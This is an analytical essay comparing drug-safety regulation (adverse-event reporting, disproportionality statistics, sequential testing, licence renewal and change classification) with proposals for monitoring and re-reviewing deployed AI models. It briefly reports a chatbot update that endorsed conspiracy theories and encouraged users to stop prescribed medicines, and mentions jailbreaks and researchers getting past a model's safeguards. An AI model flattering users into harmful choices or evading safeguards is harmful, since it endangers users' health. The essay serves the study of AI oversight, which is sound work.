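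Even a good trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, a company that tests it on 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no cases. If two million people then take the drug, about 200 will lose their livers. The company could not have designed its trials to avoid this without enrolling many more patients.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that OpenAI missed the problem partly because it is hard to anticipate all the ways people use such a product.

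On this view, a risk determination should be updated when new evidence appears rather than on a fixed schedule. A yearly review comes ten months late for a harm that appears in the second month, and it takes up reviewers' time on products that are doing fine. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) points out that reports of actual harm also leave a company less room for judgement than periodic statements of its own risks, because an event either happened or didn't.

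### From a report to a changed label

The process begins when a doctor, a patient or a manufacturer suspects that a medicine has caused harm and files a report, which doesn't require proof. In the United States, reporting is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for doctors and patients. In this system, called spontaneous reporting, the regulator waits for reports rather than looking for cases.

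The FDA received about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates, from drugs to pet food. It kept them in seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly six dollars a report. In 2026 it began merging the databases into a single system that publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter.

Staff then code each report so that it can be added to the others. They translate the description into standard terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators and drug companies share, so that "her liver stopped working" and "hepatic failure" count as the same event. American reports also record each drug's possible role, as the main suspect, a secondary suspect, a drug taken at the same time but not suspected, or one that interacted with another drug.

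The next step is to pool the reports. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* describes how companies and national authorities must send the EU's database, EudraVigilance, all serious suspected reactions to EU-approved drugs, wherever in the world they occur. Analysts then screen the database for combinations of drug and reaction that appear more often than expected.

A combination that stands out is a signal. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) requires only that the link be likely enough to justify checking. Whoever finds the signal validates it by checking that the reports contain enough evidence to proceed. A national expert who leads on that drug then confirms it, and the agency's safety committee decides how urgent it is. The committee usually asks the company that first developed the drug for its data, allows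 two months for a reply and takes another 60 days to assess the reply.

The committee often concludes that routine monitoring is enough. It can also have the company run a new safety study, write to doctors or change the product information, including the leaflet in the box. In the most serious cases, it can recommend a formal review of the drug's benefits and risks, which may end in the loss of its licence. In Europe, companies have a legal duty to keep the product information in line with current knowledge, even between reviews.

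A drug safety signal usually applies to the active substance, and so to every brand that contains it, and sometimes to a whole class of drugs. An AI regulator would want the same rule, since hundreds of products may use the same model.

### Finding a signal without counting patients

Spontaneous reports have an obvious gap. A regulator may hold 12 reports of liver injury from a new drug without knowing whether 5,000 people have taken it or 5 million. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) gets round this by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose the database looks like this:

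| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 (a) | 388 (b) | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 (c) | 99,000 (d) | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 12 of the 400 reports about the new drug, or 3 per cent. For the other drugs it makes up 1 per cent. The PRR is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3

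The analyst can divide 12 by 400 without knowing how many patients used the drug, because that number cancels. The 12 liver reports equal the number of users, times the chance that a user suffers liver injury, times the chance that somebody reports it. The other 388 equal the same number of users times the corresponding chances for everything else. Anything that makes people report all of the drug's side effects more readily, such as its novelty, also cancels.

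Small numbers can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts add other conditions. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set a minimum of three cases, a PRR of 2 and a chi-squared value of 4. Chi-squared measures how far a table departs from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The table above gives a chi-squared value of about 16, or 14 with the usual correction for small counts, so the liver injuries would count as a signal.

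Evans and colleagues tried the method on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the British database. It produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70 per cent were reactions that doctors already knew about, which suggests the method detects real reactions, and another 13 per cent probably came from the patients' underlying illness. The remaining 17 per cent, about 82 signals, needed further work, which is a manageable number for a regulator watching 15 drugs.

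Because of this cancelling, the PRR is a poor measure of the size of a risk. Suppose the new drug also causes nausea, and 400 patients report it. The drug now has 800 reports, liver injury falls to 1.5 per cent of them, and the PRR drops from 3 to 1.5. The signal disappears, although the drug injures as many livers as before. *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* warns for this reason that such ratios can suggest what to investigate but cannot estimate absolute or relative risk.

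### Testing the same data every week

Continuous monitoring also means testing the data repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each test and tests accumulating data twenty times, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to roughly 25 per cent. Testing once at the end would avoid this problem, but in drug safety monitoring, for example, any harm would be detected only after everyone had taken the drug.

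The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), pools electronic records from several health plans. Its researchers needed a method that would stay reliable when they tested the data every week. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* recounts that they chose a technique factories had used to monitor production. The statistician Abraham Wald had invented it, and his version required the analyst to specify in advance how large an increase in risk to look for. The later version, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), uses whatever increase fits the data best.

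Before starting, the analyst chooses an acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole period, say 5 per cent, and a point at which to stop. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) defines the stopping point as when a harmless product would have produced a set number of cases. The analyst uses both choices to calculate a critical value. If surveillance will end at ten expected cases, the value is about 3.5.

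Every week the analyst then compares the number of cases so far (c) with the number that normal rates of illness would produce among the people vaccinated so far (μ). The test asks how much more probable the observed count would be if the vaccine raised the risk by some factor R than if it did nothing. For rare events that occur independently, the answer is R^c × e^(−(R−1)μ). This is largest when R equals c/μ, the increase actually seen. Putting that in and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio:

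LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

If there are no more cases than expected, the ratio is zero, since the test is looking only for harm. As soon as it reaches the critical value, there is a signal. Here is an invented vaccine for which normal rates would produce one case every two weeks:

| Week | Expected cases so far | Actual cases so far | LLR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | Continue |
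| 8 | 4 | 9 | 2.3 | Continue |
| 12 | 6 | 14 | 3.9 | Signal |

An analyst doing a single test in week 8 would already have raised the alarm, because nine or more cases would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. MaxSPRT sets a higher threshold because repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm. If there had been no signal by week 20, when the expected number of cases reached ten, surveillance would have ended.

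*Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes an early use, in which the Datalink monitored a new meningitis vaccine for adolescents using weekly data from eight health plans. Silva and Kulldorff compared this kind of testing with less frequent testing and concluded that a surveillance system should collect data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive, because waiting has no statistical advantage.

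The method protects only against errors due to chance, so bad data can still mislead. When the Datalink's researchers tested their system on old records, they expected the whole-cell version of the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis to cause more seizures than the newer version, but it seemed to cause fewer. The recorded rate of seizures had been changing over the years, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data. An AI company that improved its complaint form between two versions of a model would have the same problem. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* adds that the usual plans for repeated testing assume that earlier data do not change.

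### Why the FDA built Sentinel

Spontaneous reporting is weakest when a drug makes a common illness more common. In 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken, after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller and file a report.

Congress responded in 2007 by ordering the FDA to set up a system that would actively search health data on 100 million people by 2012. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008, ran a pilot, and opened the full system in 2016.

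Sentinel mainly uses insurance claims, which record who collected which prescription and what a doctor or hospital later diagnosed. The partner insurers and health systems keep the data on their own computers in a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends the partners a program to run on their records, and they send back only summary counts.

Unlike spontaneous reports, the claims show everyone who took a drug, including those who came to no harm. The FDA can therefore calculate a rate of harm and compare it with the rate among people on a similar drug, even if no doctor suspects a problem. The FDA started with a narrow list of harms and expanded it as the system matured, a sequence that Gailmard and colleagues recommend for AI.

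### What the proposals for AI copy

The proposal from Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University is the closest to drug reporting. It would require the main AI developers to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches, malicious behaviour by a model and failures that endanger safety. Users and companies that build on the models could report anything else voluntarily. The government would offer some legal protection to those who report promptly and honestly, as American aviation does for pilots who report near misses. Existing agencies would take the reports in their own fields, so a fault in an AI medical device would go to the FDA.

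One argument for relying on reports is that they cost a regulator little to receive, while licensing, auditing and active monitoring all need a large investment at the start. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone was putting $4 billion into Anthropic. Developers already submit some reports under the EU Code's incident deadlines, but they can report only what they know about.

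Dai, Raji and colleagues want reports from the public, and they put more weight on how those reports are used. An organisation would decide in advance which patterns call for action, then collect reports about one system and look for patterns. It could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government or charity. They contrast two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to answer it, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from the complaints as a whole. The officials who run the vaccine database look for unusually frequent reactions, and have found many side effects that way.

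Logs of AI use are the closest equivalent to the insurance claims that Sentinel uses. Anthropic's tool Clio groups similar conversations from a batch of Claude conversations, then has Claude label each group, to reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Clio covers people who would never complain, including those who are pleased with an answer that is bad for them. But only Anthropic holds the conversations, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish.

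Existing incident databases provide a weaker form of continuous monitoring. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories from around the world. Both cover all AI systems, so they seldom have enough reports about one product to show a pattern. When Dai and colleagues wrote, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. That entry concerns police misconduct and gives little information about how well the software works.

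The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also supports giving governments access to developers' own data. Its *Safe before sale* (2023) calls for regulators with strong powers to investigate developers and make them produce evidence. It also proposes creating an ombudsman for complaints and requiring developers to disclose near misses and to restrict or retire any model that proves harmful.

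The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) praises the FDA's database of harms as something AI could learn from, but finds that the agency's ability to act drops sharply once a product is on sale. Before a company starts selling, it will do almost whatever the regulator asks. Monitoring gives the regulator evidence when it has the least leverage, so supporters need to say what that evidence would oblige a developer to do.

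### No count of users and no agreed list of harms

Critics of this position object that drug regulators know what a patient took and have a dictionary for classifying what went wrong, whereas AI regulators don't know how many people were exposed to a given version and have no agreed way to classify the harm. Gailmard and colleagues accept the point about exposure and say that policymakers need usage figures to judge how serious a set of incidents is.

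Spontaneous drug reports, like complaints about a model, come without a count of the people exposed, and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) works without one. The same calculation can compare two snapshots of a model. Suppose users send 2,000 complaints about a new snapshot, and 120 of them, or 6 per cent, say that it encouraged someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If the old snapshot had 50 such complaints out of 5,000, or 1 per cent, the ratio is 6, and someone should investigate. As with drugs, changes in what people report can distort the ratio. A long outage would lower it by adding irrelevant complaints about the new snapshot, and a viral post about the problem would raise it.

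A regulator that knows what fraction of users belongs to each group can also estimate rates of harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, start from the fact that a group's share of reports, divided by its share of users, equals its rate of reporting compared with the average. That ratio depends on both how often the group is harmed and how readily it reports harm. If the group reports harm at most b times as readily as the average, and its share of reports is β times its share of users, its relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group is harmed at least 1.4 times as often as average.

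They combined this with sequential testing and replayed the American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on its settings. However, doctors' published cases had already suggested looking for myocarditis. The researchers also had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated, since the official figures gave age and sex separately.

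In principle, the groups could be the users of different snapshots. That would work while several snapshots are in use side by side, or while a provider moves its customers over gradually. It fails when the provider switches an alias for everyone overnight, because the new snapshot then accounts for 100 per cent of both users and reports. The only comparison left is with the week before, when other things may also have differed. Developers who want monitoring to work therefore have a reason to release new snapshots gradually.

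A company that runs a chatbot can count how often each snapshot of the model is used, because it logs every request and can tell which snapshot answered it. A drug company, by contrast, does not know how many of its pills people swallow. Regulators lack access to the chatbot company's count. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception, because nobody logs what people do with their own copies. Outsiders can sometimes collect data themselves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos.

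There is no dictionary for AI because nobody has done the work yet. Drug regulators in different countries used different dictionaries until the late 1990s, when they and the industry produced MedDRA. An AI dictionary could begin with a few severe events that are easy to define, as Gailmard and colleagues suggest, and language models could sort the free text of other complaints into categories, much as Clio does with conversations. Some harms will still be hard to code. Dai, Raji and colleagues discuss people on Reddit who described relatives sinking into "spiritual delusions" during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Many of these cases began before the April 2025 update, so a report would have to cover a long exchange, perhaps with more than one version of the model.

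The objection is hardest to answer for the most serious risks. Someone who uses a model to write malware or plan an attack will not file an adverse event report, so only logs or outside investigators could reveal the case. Statistical tests would add little. If the expected number of biological attacks with a model's help is 0.001, a single one gives a log-likelihood ratio of 5.9, far above the critical value of 3.5, but the attack would be obvious without a test. For harms like these, monitoring has to treat earlier events as the signal, such as a jailbreak that works or a user who keeps returning to the same forbidden question.

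## The case for periodic relisting

Continuous monitoring only works once somebody has noticed a possible problem. An official may reopen a risk determination after a doctor suspects a drug, a user complains or an analyst finds an odd cluster in the logs. Supporters of periodic relisting would rather set a date in advance when permission ends unless the seller shows that it should continue.

An expiry date shifts the burden of proof to the company. When permission is open-ended, a regulator with doubts has to assemble the evidence for withdrawal, often from a company that knows far more about the product. When permission expires, the company has to make its case again, and if it can't, it loses permission even if nobody has proved harm. The French drug journal Prescrire, in *European Commission public consultation on the revision of European pharmaceutical legislation* (2024), wanted agencies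 to use renewal this way to withdraw drugs whose harms outweigh their benefits and drugs whose makers had not delivered required studies.

A scheduled review also takes place whether or not anyone has complained, so it can catch small changes that have added up and misuse that no user would report.

The review on that date covers the whole product. An analyst following up a signal looks at one drug and one reaction, whereas an assessor at a renewal has to weigh all the known benefits against all the known harms. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, calls this exercise important in *Recommendations for improving access to medicines in Europe* (2023) because new facts about a medicine's safety, effects or use may emerge once it is on sale. The same goes for AI. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 and then loosened its biology safeguards, and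 it had a reason for each change. An assessor at a scheduled review would have examined the resulting product, using any better tests that had appeared since its launch in June.

### Expiry dates in drug law and the AI Act

In the EU, a new drug's licence, called a marketing authorisation, currently lasts five years. The company can then renew it, after which it has no end date unless the regulator wants another renewal on safety grounds, according to *New Rules on the Validity of Marketing Authorisations for Medicinal Products* (2026), by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. One such ground, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in its *Guideline on the processing of renewals in the centralised procedure*, is that too few patients have taken the drug. A drug therefore goes through one renewal or, at most, two, so the scheme is only loosely periodic. A licence also lapses if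 the company doesn't start selling the drug within three years, or stops selling it for three years in a row.

Drugs approved on less evidence get shorter licences. For a serious illness that lacks a good treatment, the EU can grant a conditional licence before the company has full clinical data. The licence lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it each year while it finishes the required studies. Translarna, a treatment for a rare muscle-wasting disease, got a conditional licence in 2014. In September 2023 EMA's experts recommended against another renewal because later studies had failed to confirm that the drug worked, and the European Commission ended the licence in March 2025. Yearly renewal can therefore remove a drug without proof that it is dangerous, though Translarna stayed on sale for the year and a half between the recommendation and the Commission's decision.

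China's drug registration certificates last five years. Under rules China adopted in 2020, a company must apply for re-registration at least six months before its certificate expires. The authorities refuse if the company has not monitored the drug's quality, effectiveness and side effects, or has failed without good reason to finish the studies they required.

*Optimizing Marketing Authorization Renewals for Efficiency and Sustainable Access* (2026), by EFPIA, the trade body for Europe's research-based drug companies, compares other countries' rules for renewing drug approvals. The United States, Canada and Japan set no expiry date. Switzerland normally requires one renewal, after five years, without a full reassessment. Singapore charges an annual fee and requires no documents. More than 40 countries make companies resubmit the manufacturing and quality section of the application, usually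 every five years, even if nothing in it has changed.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can extend a four- or five-year certificate by the same length if the system passes a reassessment. But among the sensitive uses the Act lists, outside bodies certify only biometric systems such as face recognition, and not all of those. Companies that sell software for hiring or credit scoring assess it themselves, so they have no certificate that could expire.

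### Periodic safety update reports

Drug companies must also send regulators periodic safety update reports on what they have learned about a drug's safety since the last report. Each includes case reports, new studies, an estimate of how many patients took the drug and any action regulators anywhere in the world have taken over it. These reviews are scheduled, but the drug's licence doesn't expire on the date of the report. A company applying for renewal has to send one too.

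Until 2012, companies in the EU submitted safety reports for every drug on the same timetable, every six months for two years, yearly for the next two, and then every three years. EMA now publishes a list with a date for each active substance, so officials can assess all brands of a substance at once. *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulators set the interval by weighing factors such as new uses, signs of misuse and how many people have taken the drug. A new active substance gets a six-month interval. Regulators gave 13-year intervals to 1,880 of the first 3,349 entries, mostly old drugs with no pressing safety problem. All of those reports were due in 2025.

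By February 2022 there were still 1,188 entries on that date, far more than regulators could handle in a year. To spread them out, EMA's researchers asked officials at national agencies to propose intervals for 45 substances, and fitted a statistical model to the answers. A substance's age had the strongest effect, and older substances got longer intervals. A recent signal that had led to regulatory action shortened the interval by about five months. The researchers estimated that regulators could work through the postponed entries by 2038 if they assessed 1,000 substances a year instead of 868.

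Age would be a poor guide for AI, because an old product name such as deepseek-chat may refer to a model that came out last week, without the decades of evidence that an old molecule has.

### What the reports changed

*The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) examines how regulators handled 70 of these reports between mid-2008 and mid-2010. Each report covered a different biological drug, meaning one made with biotechnology, such as an antibody. In 26 cases (37 per cent), the assessment concluded that the official product information had to change. Apart from two drugs that regulators had already suspended, no assessment found that a drug's risks had come to outweigh its benefits.

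The researchers could compare consecutive reports for 45 of the drugs. Assessors had flagged 106 new possible problems in the earlier reports, and seven of these led to a change in the product information after the next one. In 66 per cent of cases, the assessors also wanted the company to correct errors in the report, supply missing data or present it differently. This is some evidence that a deadline makes sellers keep their files in order.

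Assessors required changes for 15 per cent of drugs on sale for more than ten years and 46 per cent of newer ones. The rate was highest, at 54 per cent, for drugs between their fifth and tenth years. Most drugs in the EU have had their only renewal by then, so a single review after five years misses much of what regulators later learn.

These figures cannot show how much the reports themselves achieved. Every company has to file them, so there are no drugs without reports to compare against, and doctors or database analysts might have found the same problems anyway. An earlier analysis cited by Ebbers and colleagues found that periodic reports were the earliest source of 64 per cent of a selection of safety signals, which is the best support here for the idea that scheduled reviews catch things first. The Ebbers study also looked only at reports, not at renewal decisions, where the regulator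 can let a licence end.

### The EU drops routine renewal

In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a reform of EU drug law that ends routine renewal. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026 and the new laws enter into force on 23 December, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028.

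Under the final compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), a marketing authorisation will be valid indefinitely by default. The Commission can limit a new authorisation to five years if EMA's scientific opinion raises a safety reason. The company must then apply for renewal at least nine months before the authorisation expires, and EMA re-evaluates the benefits and risks. Once renewed, the authorisation has no further expiry date.

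EMA's reason was to avoid "the unnecessary administrative burden linked to renewals", as quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Medicine approval times in Europe to be cut by almost 15%*. EFPIA argues at more length that five-yearly reviews repeat work regulators already do and take up staff who could be inspecting factories or investigating safety signals. Regulators now collect reports of side effects continuously, inspect factories and review changes to a drug as companies make them, and they can suspend a licence whenever they find a serious risk.

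In 2023, when the change was still a Commission proposal, BEUC warned that it would weaken the system at the expense of patients' safety. It wanted to keep the five-year re-evaluation for all medicines except possibly generics (copies of established drugs). Prescrire asked Parliament to reject the change, but members did not vote to do so.

Expiry dates remain for the drugs that regulators know least about. Under the compromise text, conditional licences last one year at a time for the first three years and two years at a time after that. If a drug is licensed without full data because the company has good reasons for being unable to provide it, EMA will reassess the licence within two years and then at intervals that depend on the risk. The EU had already made a similar change for animal medicines. According to *Renewals*, a page by HMA, the network of national medicines agencies, routine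 renewal of those licences ended in January 2022, again with exceptions. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/6* (2019), a veterinary licence granted in exceptional circumstances still lasts only a year.

A newly released AI model is more like these exceptions than like a drug that has been on sale for a decade, because nobody has had time to collect much evidence about it. EFPIA itself recommends permanent licences only where a regulator already has strong systems for monitoring side effects, inspecting producers and controlling changes. No AI regulator has comparable systems yet, so the EU's decision about drugs is a weak argument against expiry dates for AI.

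### How stale a listing gets

A more serious difficulty for periodic relisting is the speed at which AI products change. Suppose that updates arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per week, and that a reviewer assesses whatever version is in use every T weeks. Just after a review, the assessed version and the version in use are the same. They are still the same t weeks later only if no update has arrived, and the probability of that is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the determination is about the version people are using:

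(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For the rest of the time the listing is stale:

Stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With an update every five weeks, λ is 0.2. If reviews come every 26 weeks, λT is 5.2 and the stale share is about 81 per cent. The table also gives figures for an update every 60 days, roughly the rate at which Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek replaced their models in 2026.

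| Time between reviews | Stale share, update every 5 weeks | Stale share, update every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9% | 6% |
| 4 weeks | 31% | 20% |
| 3 months | 64% | 49% |
| 6 months | 81% | 69% |
| 1 year | 90% | 84% |
| 4 years | 98% | 96% |

The EU Code sets a six-month interval for updated Model Reports, and AI Act certificates for the listed sensitive uses last at most four years. Fixed dates suit drugs much better than AI models. If a drug changes once in ten years on average and is renewed every five, its listing is out of date about 21 per cent of the time.

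The assumption that updates arrive at random favours the reviewer, because random updates tend to bunch and three updates between two reviews make a listing no more stale than one does. If a developer released exactly every five weeks, a four-weekly review would leave the listing stale about 40 per cent of the time on average, rather than the 31 per cent expected with random updates. The figure depends on how the release and review dates line up, and a developer who knows the review date can release just after it.

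The formula also assumes that a review takes no time. If testing takes four weeks, which the EU Code gives as an example of enough time for most risks, a determination is four weeks old when the reviewer issues it. The share of time it is current is then multiplied by e^(−4λ), or 0.45 in this example, so four-weekly reviews would leave the listing stale 69 per cent of the time.

Many updates, however, do not change the risk. If only one in five does, the relevant λ is a fifth as large, and the stale share under six-monthly review falls from 81 to 38 per cent, although someone still has to determine which updates matter.

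A reviewer who relies on fixed dates alone would have to assess a frequently updated model almost every week to keep its listing current 90% of the time. Less frequent reviews can still limit how far small changes add up before anyone assesses the whole product. With reviews every six months and an update every five weeks, an average of about five updates would accumulate between reviews.

### Formalities, unchanged products and lapses

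Critics of relisting say that reviews on a fixed date become formalities. Prescrire, which supports such reviews, raised the same concern in *Five-year re-evaluation of marketing authorisation* (2003), when the EU was debating an earlier reform. It wanted assessors to have enough time, and to search the scientific literature and other agencies' databases themselves rather than depend on what the company chose to send. It particularly wanted them to look at trials that compared the drug with an established treatment. An AI review would become a formality if a developer could resubmit last year's safety report with a new date. A regulator could prevent that by choosing the tests and running them on the current snapshot.

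None of the 70 assessments by European regulators went against a drug. This could mean the critics are right, or that all the drugs were still worth having, and the study can't distinguish between the two.

Critics also object that fixed dates waste effort on products that haven't changed. The low rate of label changes for drugs more than ten years old supports this objection, and the EU's variable reporting intervals are the usual answer. The objection is weak for leading AI models, because at one update every 60 days, a model has only about a 5 per cent chance of going six months unchanged. It is stronger for products built on a fixed snapshot of a model, such as a recruitment company's. Even then, someone may have found a new jailbreak or a better test since the last review, so a short review of the new evidence would make more sense than none. Similarly, where drug renewals continue,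 EFPIA suggests that assessors concentrate on new safety data and important manufacturing changes.

Reviewing riskier products more often can mean keeping fewer listings current. Suppose a regulator reviews two products once a year and has capacity for one extra review. The first product changes about once a year, and the extra review would raise the share of time for which its listing is current from 63 to 79 per cent. The other changes every five weeks, and the extra review would raise its share only from 10 to 19 per cent. A regulator that wanted as many current listings as possible would therefore neglect the product that changes fastest. To set shorter intervals for riskier products, it has to give extra weight to those that could do the most harm.

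An expiry date matters to a seller mainly because permission lapses automatically when it passes. Under the EU's compromise text, a licence with an end date stays valid while the authorities consider a renewal application that arrived on time, however long they take. This keeps patients from losing a medicine because the authorities were slow. EFPIA warns that delayed renewals can interrupt supply, and that in some countries a company cannot even update its safety information until the renewal is granted.

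Copying that last rule for AI would be a mistake because it would hold back fixes such as the classifier Anthropic trained after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. A better rule would let safety fixes go ahead during a review and end permission only when the developer is late. That would still leave a loophole, because permission would continue for products that a regulator with a long backlog hadn't reviewed.

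## The case for review triggered by change

Supporters of change-triggered review want reviewers to act when the maker changes a product, before the new version reaches anyone. Expiry dates apply whether or not a product has changed, and monitoring finds harm only after it has begun. Supporters would also match the effort to the size of the change. A corrected spelling mistake needs only a log entry, while a new model released under an old name needs a full assessment, even if the last one was two weeks ago.

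Suppose a developer updates its product about ten times a year, and two of those updates change the risk. A reviewer who can pick out those two does two assessments a year, the same as under six-monthly relisting. But under relisting, a risky update could be in use for nearly six months before anyone assessed it, whereas a change trigger can hold it back until the review is over.

Many existing rules date from a time when products changed slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* argues that revalidating a product at every major update is a minor problem for software retrained occasionally, but a major one for software that learns in near real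 time. Supporters of change triggers therefore want several levels of review.

### How the EU grades changes to drugs

European drug regulators have sorted changes this way for years. Under Commission Regulation 1234/2008, a company that wants to change an approved drug, its manufacture or its leaflet must work out which class of "variation" the change falls into.

| Class | Typical change | What the company must do |
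|---|---|---|
| Type IA (little or no effect) | Dropping one of several factories | Make the change, then notify the regulator within 12 months, or at once for a few kinds such as a new company address |
| Type IB (minor) | A longer shelf life, backed by tests | Notify the regulator and wait 30 days; if the regulator doesn't object, the change can go ahead |
| Type II (major) | Use against a new disease | Wait for approval, normally after a 60-day assessment |
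| Extension | A new strength, or an injection as well as a tablet | Apply much as for a new drug |

A published guideline lists individual changes and the conditions each must meet to stay in its class, so an inspector can check a company's choice against a text the company didn't write. An unclassified change counts as Type IB by default, and the regulator can move it up to Type II, so in cases of doubt the regulator hears about the change before patients are exposed to it. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets each AI developer define "substantially modified" for itself.

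The system also lets companies make urgent safety changes before doing the paperwork. A company that learns of a new danger can restrict a drug's use or add a warning once it has told the regulator and heard no objection within 24 hours.

### A new application or a note in the file

American device makers make the first decision themselves. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker submits its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most moderate-risk devices go through a lighter process called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate.

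The maker of a 510(k) device must file again for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The rule is stricter for high-risk devices, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness normally needs a supplement to the original application. Makers record smaller changes in their own files. Makers of high-risk devices also list these changes in periodic reports to the FDA, but makers of 510(k) devices don't have to report them.

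Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a device maker answers a series of questions to decide whether an update needs a new filing. If the update only closes a security hole or returns the software to the specification that the FDA cleared, a note in the file is normally enough. The maker should file again if the update creates a new risk of serious harm, requires a new safeguard against one, or could significantly affect how well the device works clinically. If the maker decides wrongly, the FDA may not find out until an inspector reads the file or patients are harmed.

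### The predetermined change control plan

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the maker's answers. A company that significantly changed its software every two months and filed again for each change would therefore always have an application pending.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes along with the device. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, changes consistent with an approved plan don't require a supplement or a new 510(k). The FDA can attach conditions, such as performance requirements or a duty to notify if the changed device doesn't work as intended.

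The guidance now in force is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025 to replace a December 2024 version with the same title. Both describe a plan in three parts, which the 2024 text sets out in detail:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA asks for a small number of specific changes that testing can verify, such as better accuracy after retraining or compatibility with a new scanner. The maker says how often to expect updates, whether the software will update itself, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.
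2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It covers how the maker will collect data and keep test data apart from training data, how it will retrain the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how the maker will release it, tell users and monitor it. The maker fixes the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with those risks.

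When an update is ready, the maker checks that it is on the list and that the testing followed the protocol. If so, the maker releases the update and records it. An update that isn't on the list goes through the ordinary questions about significance. Even a listed update will probably need a new application if the maker departed from the protocol. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it promised to use. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device.

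Few makers have used these plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them in 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. The first dates from the third quarter of 2023, and the FDA didn't finish its guidance until December 2024, so the low figure may partly reflect how new the procedure is. Some makers may also not intend to change their devices much. Dabek and colleagues suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified.

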